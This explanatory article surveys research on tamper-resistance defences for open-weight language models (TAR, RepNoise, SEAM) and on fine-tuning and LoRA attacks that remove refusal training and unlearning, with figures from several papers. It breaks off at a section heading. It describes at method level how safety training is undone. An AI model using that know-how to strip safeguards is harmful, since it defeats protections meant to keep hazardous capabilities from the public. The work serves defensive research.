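# Why tamper-resistance defences for open-weight models fail on unseen attacks and on LoRA fine-tuning

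## Open-weight models, tampering, and what a defence promises

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of trained numbers that determine what it does, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss language models are examples. Developers usually train such a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it, but anyone who downloads it can train it further, and a short training run will often undo that safeguard. A tamper-resistance defence is training done before release that is meant to keep a safeguard working after further training by others. Researchers have proposed dozens of these defences, and other researchers have kept breaking them, often with attacks only slightly different from the ones the designers had planned for.

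### What a release gives away

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, and users only exchange text with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes several protections that depend on this arrangement and are lost when the weights are released. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, so a user with a private copy can leave them switched off. The company no longer sees what people ask, so it cannot watch for misuse, check who its customers are or cut off an account. It also cannot fix mistakes in copies people have already downloaded. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model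 that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The same openness makes these models useful. Outsiders can study, adapt and run them without asking permission, and the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the frontier. But the only developer protections that come with a downloaded model are those trained into its weights, and the user can change the weights.

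*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "model tampering" to mean modifications to a model's weights or to its latent activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A tampering attack is any such change made to remove a safeguard. A jailbreak prompt, by contrast, leaves the model unmodified and uses wording that gets past the safeguard. Most of the research concerns one kind of tampering, fine-tuning.

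### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. The procedure computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired answers a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would respond to a small change, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

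θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the set of all the weights, t is the step number, L is the loss and η is the learning rate. Full fine-tuning repeats this step tens to thousands of times and can change every weight.

A handful of settings govern the run:

- The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights.
- Warm-up means starting with a very small learning rate and raising it over the first steps, so that early gradients do not throw the model off course.
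- The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps; a common one, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to size the step for each weight separately.
- The batch is the group of examples behind a single gradient, and a larger batch gives a steadier one.
- The random seed fixes the chance elements of the run, such as the order of the examples.

These five settings matter for security because the attacker chooses them and the defender has to guess them. They can also affect a model's safety when nobody means harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned a chat model on a harmless dataset and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened its safety training more.

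Full fine-tuning of a large model needs a great deal of memory, and most people who adapt models avoid it. They use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which changes or adds only a small number of parameters. The commonest method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W exactly as it is and adds a correction to it:

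W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. Training adjusts only A and B. The constant α scales the correction. Hu and colleagues note that, with Adam, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from the released model.

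At rank r, LoRA trains r × (inputs + outputs) parameters for one matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023), while full fine-tuning trains inputs × outputs. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters instead of 16,777,216, or one in 128. Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the user can permanently add the correction into W, which leaves an ordinary model that runs no slower than before.

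The product BA has the same shape as W, so full fine-tuning can make any change to a matrix that LoRA can, and LoRA approaches full fine-tuning as r grows. Even so, defences that withstood full fine-tuning have failed against LoRA more than once.

### Refusal and knowledge restriction

Safeguards inside the weights come in two kinds, and an attacker has to do different things to defeat each. Refusal leaves the relevant knowledge in the model and is meant to stop the model from using it, while knowledge restriction is meant to ensure that the model doesn't have the knowledge.

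Ordinary safety training produces refusal, which an attacker can remove by changing how the model responds, without teaching it anything new. Knowledge restriction usually comes from "unlearning", which is training that lowers performance on a forget set (data on what the model should no longer know) while keeping it steady on a retain set (data on what it should still know). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that jailbreaking a model is no use to an attacker if the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. If unlearning has removed the knowledge, an attacker must find suitable data and teach it again. If the knowledge is still there but hard to reach, the attacker's task is much more like removing a refusal. Researchers disagree about whether current methods remove knowledge or only make it hard to reach.

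### What "tamper-resistant" means

The definition that most later work builds on comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper that introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a defence that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Let θ_G be the released weights with safeguard G in place. Let S measure safety and C measure general ability. An attack a takes the released weights and returns new ones, a(θ_G). With thresholds and a budget written in explicitly, the safeguard is tamper-resistant for a class of attacks 𝒜 if

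S(a(θ_G)) ≥ s for every attack a in 𝒜 that costs no more than B, and C(θ_G) ≥ c.

The second condition rules out the trivial defence of overwriting the weights with random noise. A modest amount of fine-tuning would then recover none of the model's capabilities, whether dangerous or harmless.

The budget B limits how much retraining an attacker can do, because nobody expects a safeguard to survive an unlimited amount. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit. They exclude attackers whose budget is a significant fraction of the model's original training budget, since those attackers could build their own unguarded model. Papers variously measure B in steps, tokens, computation or effort, which makes their claims hard to compare.

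*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong resistance from weak resistance. Strong resistance means that harmful training never pushes the model past a set level of harmfulness, however many steps the attacker takes. Weak resistance means only that reaching that level takes at least a certain number of steps, which the defender tries to make too expensive for the attacker. Weak resistance is the realistic aim because, according to Casper and colleagues, an attacker with enough data and enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. The 2024 paper adds that resistance should extend to harmful data the defender never saw, and that the model should preferably remain trainable on harmless tasks, because otherwise honest users would have a reason to remove the defence.

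The strength of a resistance claim depends on which attacks 𝒜 contains. A defender cannot train against every possible attack, so defenders usually simulate some, called the training attacks, and optimise the model to withstand those. If 𝒜 contains only the training attacks, the claim may be true and still give almost no information about what happens after release, when the attacker can choose any data, settings and method. An attack that differs from every training attack in data, settings, method or length is an unseen attack. A mathematical proof that covers only a stated class of attacks has the same limitation. It is an attack-relative guarantee, which does not apply to attacks outside that class.

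*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to the simulated attack can substantially weaken a defence. The paper tested four published defences, changing one part of the attack at a time. One set of tests replaced the harmful data with other data on the same subject, and another altered a training setting such as the learning rate. A third rewrote the released weights in an equivalent form, so that the model computed exactly the same outputs as before but further training acted on it differently. In many cases, the defended model relearned the harmful capability nearly as well as one that had never had a defence. Most of the experiments used image generators and image classifiers, with a smaller set on language models, so the figures should not be applied to chat models. In the third set of tests, the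 two versions of the model behaved identically before further training, so a defence that works for only one of them depends on which form of the weights the developer happened to release.

Because a defence is meant to hold "for every attack", it should be judged by its worst-case result, which is the outcome of the most successful attack that anyone tried. Many papers instead report an average over attacks. A defence that stops nineteen attacks out of twenty has an excellent average, but it won't stop a competent attacker, who will use the twentieth.

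### How testers measure success

Knowledge restriction is usually measured with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It consists of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so random guessing scores 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues count 4,157 questions; Tamirisa and colleagues use a set of 3,668. The questions deliberately avoid the most dangerous material and ask about its precursors, neighbours and components. This makes the benchmark safe to publish but limits what a score can show. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

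Testers measure refusal by sending the model harmful requests and grading its replies. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 and reported the share that received a 5 as the harmfulness rate. StrongREJECT, a more recent grader, scores each reply from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Counting refusals alone would not detect when a model agrees to a request but produces nonsense.

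Both the defence and the attack have to leave the model useful, because nobody would want a useless defended model and an attacker gains nothing from a useless attacked one. In *TamperBench*, a toolkit for comparing defences under a common set of attacks, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, their search turned up models that the grader rated very harmful but that might have been too damaged to help anyone.

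Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge, then attacked the resulting models. Their results show why the measures should be considered together. The table gives scores for the original model and three of the methods. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test and MT-Bench grades written conversation. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | WMDP biology, before attack | WMDP biology, after the best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
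|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

Before any attack, representation rerouting looks close to ideal, because the model scores near chance on hazardous biology and loses almost no ability elsewhere. The best tampering attack restores most of the lost biology score. TAR resisted tampering far better than any other method in the study, but its conversation score had collapsed, and Che and colleagues report that their TAR models often struggled with basic fluency. This makes it hard to know how much credit TAR deserves for its resistance.

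### From 2023 to the present

Modern concern about tampering dates from the autumn of 2023, when two groups showed how little it took to remove ordinary refusal training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on between 10 and 100 harmful examples. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, and the training cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat went from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and only five gradient steps, and to about 80% with fifty examples. A well-meaning user can also damage a safeguard without noticing. One round of training on Alpaca, a popular dataset with no harmful purpose, raised the rate to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% for Llama.

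Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did the same to a model ten times larger, using LoRA with the frozen weights stored at reduced precision to save memory. They needed one graphics processor and less than $200. The original model had refused 744 of 783 harmful requests across seven categories, and the altered model refused 5. The altered model scored 0.63 on MMLU, a test of general ability, compared with 0.62 for the original. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that the computing time needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

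Nobody had designed those safeguards to resist fine-tuning, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a purpose-built safeguard could do better. Later results are more relevant. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that current safeguards improve a model's baseline safety but do not remove the harmful knowledge it learned in pretraining. A company preprint suggests that size does not help much either. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) report cutting refusals on a 320-billion-parameter open-weight model by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven benchmarks, with no detected loss of ability.

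In TamperBench, the broadest test so far, Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of different settings for each pairing of attack and model. Five of the models had published defences, including TAR. All 21 had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74, with general ability largely intact.

Papers that propose defences nonetheless often report success against thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues compare this with the best result they know of from testers who did not design the defence, which is resistance to around several hundred training steps. Their wording makes the comparison a little unfair, because each step uses a whole batch of examples, so several hundred steps may well use several thousand examples. Hossain and colleagues restate the comparison with steps on both sides, which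 makes the gap look wider.

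## The view that resistance can be trained in

Fine-tuning starts from the weights the developer released, and some starting weights make a task much easier to learn than others. Researchers had already used this in meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps of training. The same search with its goal reversed might find weights that make a chosen task hard to learn. Weak resistance would be enough if retraining cost so much that an attacker gained little from having downloaded the model.

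### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Their aim, which they call task blocking, is a model that stays good at a desired task and gives an attacker no head start on a harmful one. They measure the head start against a model of the same design whose weights are random:

head start = max M(f(θ, D)) − max M(f(θ_random, D))

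Here D is the attacker's dataset, f is a fine-tuning procedure, M is performance on the harmful task, and each maximum is over all the procedures the attacker has the resources to try. If the formula's value is zero or below, the attacker would do just as well starting from scratch. The formula measures a worst-case result because it uses the attacker's best procedure.

The algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop measures how well the attacked copy performs that task, then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will do worse. A further term keeps performance on the desired task high. During training, MLAC also tunes the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer to make the attack as effective as possible.

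On a yes-or-no task, the easiest way for a model to give the attacker a terrible score is to answer wrongly every time. This is no real defence, because a model that is reliably wrong still contains all the information, and the attacker only needs to swap the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore designed MLAC to recalibrate the attacked copy's answers in the attacker's favour before scoring them.

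The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a set of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify each person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. Henderson and colleagues replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their" because, with the original pronouns left in, even a model with random weights reached 90% accuracy on gender after ten examples. They gave the attacker 50 attempts at finding good fine-tuning settings and repeated the search six times with different data. At every dataset size, the blocked model was about as bad at identifying gender as a model with random weights.

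Two comparisons support the idea that the protection comes from simulating the attack. With K set to zero, the method gave no visible protection; it still tries to remove gender information from the model, but it simulates no fine-tuning. With K at 16, performance after the attack was close to random, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. If this held for large models, a developer could protect against long attacks by simulating short ones, which would take little compute.

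Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that the developer has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. They left larger models, related datasets and stronger attackers to later work, including attackers who use adapter layers, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

### How TAR works

TAR applies the same two-loop design to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights. It begins with an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use random mapping. This method assigns a fixed random vector to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the forget set, and trains the model until its activations for that token line up with the vector at every layer. Training on the retain set at the same time preserves general ability.

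Tamper-resistance training then repeats the following steps, 750 times in the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity experiments:

1. Pick one of the training attacks and run it for 64 steps on a copy of the current weights θ.
2. Test the attacked copy on hazardous text that the attack did not train on, and compute a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, which is high if the attack has worked.
3. Compute the gradient that would lower this loss.
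4. Compute a second gradient, from a retain loss that measures damage to the unattacked model's general ability.
5. Combine the two gradients and move θ one step. Discard the attacked copy.

The full objective is to find the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

E is the average over attacks drawn from the training set, D_TR is the hazardous text used for scoring, and D_retain is the retain set. The two λ values, 4 and 1 for biology, balance resistance against general ability. This objective rewards a good average over the training attacks, although the definition of tamper resistance requires the safeguard to survive every attack in a class.

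The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_G0(x)‖²]

L_LM is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on a retain-set text x. The other part penalises any difference between the model's activations h on x and those of the model after the initial safeguard, G0.

Step 3 hides a difficulty. Changing the starting weights also changes every later step of the attack, so an exact gradient would have to trace the effect through all 64 steps. For billions of weights this is impractical. TAR uses a first-order approximation instead. It writes the attacked weights as the starting weights plus a displacement,

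attack(θ) = θ + attack′(θ),

and treats the displacement as fixed. Under that assumption, the gradient at the attacked weights is also the gradient at the starting weights. In practice, TAR works out which small change would have made the attacked copy safer and makes that change to the original. Calculated this way, the update ignores how the change would alter the course of the next attack.

Even with the approximation, simulating attacks takes a lot of compute, so TAR uses each run to simulate several attacks of different lengths. The weights after 8 steps of a 64-step attack are what an 8-step attack would have produced, so TAR scores the copy at intervals, for example every four steps, and treats each scored point as the end of a separate attack. Training used eight high-end graphics processors.

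### Why entropy replaced cross-entropy

A fine-tuning attacker lowers cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. MLAC's outer loop does the opposite, pushing cross-entropy up in the attacked copy. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems when they tried this on a large language model. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training can diverge. The defence also learned to produce a very large loss during the first few steps of the simulated attack while the loss at later steps stayed low, so an attacker would recover quickly from a bad start.

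TAR instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log(128,256), about 11.76. In the paper's comparison, training with entropy eventually kept the attacker's loss high at all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the goal as a flat, high loss curve for the attacker, rather than one that only starts higher.

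Cross-entropy's lack of an upper limit can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison used a capped version and the attacker still recovered. Another plausible reason resembles the flipped-label problem in MLAC. A model can have high cross-entropy by being confidently wrong, which may be easy to reverse, whereas high entropy requires it to favour no answer. The paper presents entropy's advantage as an experimental finding.

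The change seems to have mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B with capped cross-entropy, the model averaged 50.6% on the WMDP biology questions after attack, compared with 35.2% for TAR. The MLAC model also lost more general ability.

Refusal training needs a different loss, because a model that guesses blindly cannot refuse politely. TAR uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. The simulated attack trains a copy of the model on harmful answers, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to the harmful answer.

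### The attacks TAR trained on and the attacks it faced

The strength of TAR's evidence depends on how much the test attacks differed from the training attacks. For biology, there were six training attacks and 26 test attacks. In the table, numbers in brackets show how many attacks have that property. "Pile biology" is biology text from the Pile, a large public text collection, and "Camel biology" is a dataset from the Camel AI project. Both belong to the forget set.

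| | Six training attacks | 26 test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 64 | 500 |
| Data | Pile biology (2); Camel biology (2); retain set, then Pile biology (2) | Pile biology (20); retain set only (2); forget set, then retain set (2); hazardous biology text absent from TAR's training (2) |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (3); 4 × 10⁻⁵ (3) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵ (24); 2 × 10⁻⁶ (2) |
| Optimiser | AdamW, a variant of Adam | AdamW (20); three others (6) |
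| Learning-rate schedule | No warm-up | No warm-up (21); 30-step warm-up (3); periodic restarts (2) |
| Batch size | 64 | 64 (22); 32 (2); 128 (2) |
| Method | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning (24); LoRA (2) |

The training attacks use one recipe with three choices of data and two learning rates. The test attacks vary much more and all run nearly eight times as long, but they still closely resemble the training attacks. Most change only one or two settings, 24 of the 26 use only kinds of text that also appear in training, and none uses a higher learning rate than the training attacks did.

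Tamirisa and colleagues fixed many of the tests early in the project and added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions. This is a reasonable way to build a defence, and it made the tests harder. But they knew about the test attacks while they were still improving TAR, so the tests can't show how well it would resist an attacker they had never thought of.

### What the tests found

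The next table gives average scores after attack on the three WMDP subjects, and general ability before any attack. RMU, an unlearning method from the paper that introduced WMDP, serves here as a defence with no tamper-resistance training. The chemistry and cybersecurity suites had 24 attacks each because Tamirisa and colleagues could not obtain a good enough set of unseen hazardous text for those subjects.

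| Subject | Undefended | RMU, after attack | TAR, after attack | General ability, undefended | General ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Biology is the most informative row because the undefended model scored highest there, 45.5 points above the 25% expected from guessing. After attack, TAR averaged 10.2 points above chance, so the attacks recovered less than a quarter of the undefended model's margin. The same attacks brought RMU back to an average of 39.9 points above chance, close to the undefended score, so weak attacks alone don't explain TAR's result.

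These figures are the best evidence for the view that resistance can be trained in. An unlearning method that looked fine before attack failed against almost every attack, while a method that simulated attacks during training held up much better on average. But the average conceals failures. The early version of the paper says that TAR was not robust to the LoRA attacks and that future work could easily fix this.

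Tamirisa and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one part of TAR at a time. With random mapping alone, the biology score was 27.3% before attack and averaged 61.6% after it. With the simulated attacks alone, the score was 47.3% before attack and 35.5% after. The simulated attacks therefore account for nearly all the resistance, while random mapping lowers the score before attack.

That second result is odd, because almost every attack in the suite trained the model on biology text, yet its biology score fell by about 12 points. The attacks most likely damaged the model. Consistent with this, Tamirisa and colleagues report in their discussion of limitations that where TAR keeps the hazardous score low after an attack, general ability is low too. They consider this acceptable because the attacker then has to keep the model useful. But it means that TAR's resistance may come partly from the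 attacks breaking the model, and a broken model scores near 25% whatever knowledge it still contains.

The gains on refusal were smaller. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five full fine-tuning attacks, each consisting of ten passes through 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. They then tried a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary refusal-trained model. Before any fine-tuning, however, TAR was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model (31.4% against 14.7%) and had a lower MT-Bench conversation score (6.3 out of 10 against 8.1).

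### From 64 steps to 500

TAR's safeguard lasted well beyond the 64 steps of attack that TAR simulates, although one that failed at step 65 would have fully met the training objective. In one 1,000-step attack that Tamirisa and colleagues plotted, the attacked model's entropy stayed close to the theoretical maximum for roughly the first 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. Against LLMU, another unlearning method, the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to reach a loss low enough to restore the hazardous knowledge.

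Protection lasts longer when the attacks simulated in training are longer. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then ran a 1,000-step attack on each. With longer simulations, the attacker's loss stayed higher and remained high for longer. Henderson and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in BERT-tiny. For supporters of the view, this is the most encouraging result, because it suggests that a developer can make a model more resistant by using more computing power.

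In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues described resistance to thousands of steps, with some attacks lasting 5,000, but in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 they claim hundreds. Between the two versions, outside researchers found that the result at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a bug that made the test attacks reuse example orders from training. After fixing it, they found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps in nearly all the attacks and variable after that. Each score in the published results is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

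Five hundred steps is still almost eight times the length of any simulated attack, so TAR's resistance does generalise to longer attacks, but only in this one respect. A longer run with the same kind of data and settings follows a training trajectory that TAR has already blocked near its start. An attack with a different method or a much higher learning rate may follow a different trajectory, and the experiments on attack length do not test whether TAR blocks it.

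### What Tamirisa and colleagues concede

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that they built TAR for supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind in which the attacker supplies example text, and they call for tests with other forms of tampering. They also say that larger models would need more efficient training. They present tamper resistance as a supplement to other protections, because determined attackers can eventually get round it.

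Fine-tuning may also ruin the model for honest users if their data contains some of the material TAR is designed to block. Data far from the blocked subject seems to be safe. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology version on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The paper has no comparable test for users such as a university biology department, whose data is more likely to overlap with the blocked material.

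### RepNoise: removing what the attacker would reuse

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposes RepNoise, a way to make a model hard to retrain without simulating attacks. The paper argues that ordinary safety training is easy to undo because it leaves the model's internal representations of harmful material (the patterns of activation that encode it) in place and only bypasses them, so a short fine-tuning run can reconnect them. RepNoise tries to destroy these representations before the model is released.

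Its loss has three terms:

L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

- ℓ_stability is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, which preserves general ability.
- ℓ_ascent is the prediction loss on harmful text. The minus sign means that training pushes this loss up.
- ℓ_noise measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random Gaussian noise, and training pushes them towards noise at every layer.

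The noise term is new. Raising the loss on harmful text can stop the model's final layers from using harmful information while earlier layers still carry it. If the activations are indistinguishable from noise, they carry no information about the text that produced them, so fine-tuning has no harmful information to reconnect to the final layers.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat, using BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's replies from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to 0.74. After the same attack, the model defended with RepNoise scored 0.12, but it scored 0.70 when the defence was trained without its noise term. Across six combinations of learning rate and dataset size, the RepNoise model scored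 between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise lowered general benchmark scores by at most 0.02, far less than TAR did, and the model could still learn harmless text-writing tasks as well as before.

RepNoise also held when Rosati and colleagues left categories of harm, such as crime and violence, out of its training and then used them in attacks. Undefended models scored between 0.40 and 0.81 after these attacks, while RepNoise scored at most 0.14, so its protection extended beyond the questions it had trained on.

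The RepNoise paper froze some layers during defensive training to test whether the defence had to change more than the top of the network. Freezing the top layers made little difference, while freezing the earliest ten removed all protection. After RepNoise, a simple classifier trained on the activations was also worse at telling harmful from harmless inputs, which fits the claim that the method removes some information. The classifier could still partly tell them apart, so some information evidently survived.

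Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates and larger datasets could still defeat RepNoise. The withheld categories came from BeaverTails, the same dataset used for the rest of the defence, and switching to another set of harmful questions broke it. Training on harmful questions also did not protect against an attack that taught the model to write toxic text. Rosati and colleagues add that defenders are unlikely to have data that closely resembles the attacker's, which is a serious problem because RepNoise depends on such data. A later survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that defences applied before release may share limits against attackers who adapt to them.

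### SEAM: making the attack destroy the model

TAR's attacked models tended to lose their general ability as a side effect. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) make that loss the goal. They argue that earlier defences make an attack harder but leave the model trainable on harmful data. Following the gradient still reduces the loss on that data, so an attacker who takes larger steps, or more of them, eventually succeeds. Their method, SEAM, tries to make every such step also damage the model's general ability.

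It does this by comparing two gradients. Let g_a be the gradient on harmful data and g_b the gradient on harmless data. SEAM trains the model to minimise the cosine similarity between them, which is −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions. An attacker who takes a step of size η against g_a changes the loss on harmless data by approximately

−η (g_a · g_b)

When the gradients oppose each other, their product is negative, so the change is positive and the model gets worse at harmless tasks. This damage should accumulate as the attacker keeps training.

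SEAM combines this term with two others. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps and damages the model more in the process. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and in the experiments it was essential for keeping the model usable. Training on a similarity between gradients would normally require second derivatives, which take far too much computation for a large model. Wang and colleagues estimate their effect by moving the weights slightly, recomputing the gradients and taking the difference, and they prove a bound on the error of the estimate. The bound applies to the accuracy of SEAM's training and does not guarantee resistance to any attack.

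In one test, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven BeaverTails categories and attacked Llama-2-7b with the other seven. Harmfulness is the classifier's average score as a percentage, and ability is the average score on four general benchmarks.

| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
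| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Wang and colleagues call this pattern a "no-win situation" for the attacker, because a weak attack achieves little and a strong one leaves a model that can't do anything well. When they removed the gradient-similarity term, attacks no longer reduced general ability, which is good evidence that the mechanism works as intended. They also varied the optimiser, the amount of data and the fine-tuning method, including LoRA, and report that none of these attacks succeeded. Their highest learning rate was five times the highest in TAR's biology tests.

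The claim slightly overstates the results. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% while ability stays above 30%. By that rule, the weakest attack in the table succeeds, with harmfulness at 11.7% and ability almost intact, although it is much less effective than against the undefended model. The attacks were also short. The default attack used 1,000 examples (250 steps with batches of four), whereas a 500-step attack on TAR with batches of 64 used 32,000.

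A bigger uncertainty is whether SEAM can resist an attacker who knows about the trap. SEAM relies on harmful training also damaging the model's general ability, but an attacker can train on harmless data at the same time to preserve that ability. Wang and colleagues tried this, along with random changes to the gradients, and report that SEAM stayed robust. Mixing in harmless data did weaken the trap, though. With a fifth of the training examples harmful and the rest harmless, SEAM's ability score remained at 50.8%, and its harmfulness reached 9.5%, just under the threshold, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The model resisted this attack without collapsing, so collapse cannot explain its resistance. Wang and colleagues leave attacks designed to preserve ability, and tests on very large models, to future research.

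## The view that such defences block only the attacks they were tuned on

Security researchers draw a less hopeful conclusion from the same evidence. TAR's designers chose the attacks it faced, and a real attacker will choose others. On this view, training against simulated attacks makes a model obstruct those attacks and similar ones, but a small change that takes the attacker no extra effort can get past the defence.

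Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR and RepNoise under a series of such small changes. They first published the results in December 2024. Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 work that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten examples. His co-authors included Peter Henderson, who led the work on self-destructing models whose two-loop design TAR adopts, and Nicholas Carlini, who had been breaking defences for image classifiers since at least 2017.

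They gave both defences favourable conditions. They attacked the designers' released models, started from the designers' own code, and checked with the designers that their reimplementations were correct. They also used only fine-tuning, the kind of tampering that the designers claimed both defences could resist. For TAR, they used the biology version and, at its designers' request, mostly the newer of two releases. Failure under these conditions counts more against the defences than failure against an unusual attack that the designers had ruled out.

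### The same attack, run again

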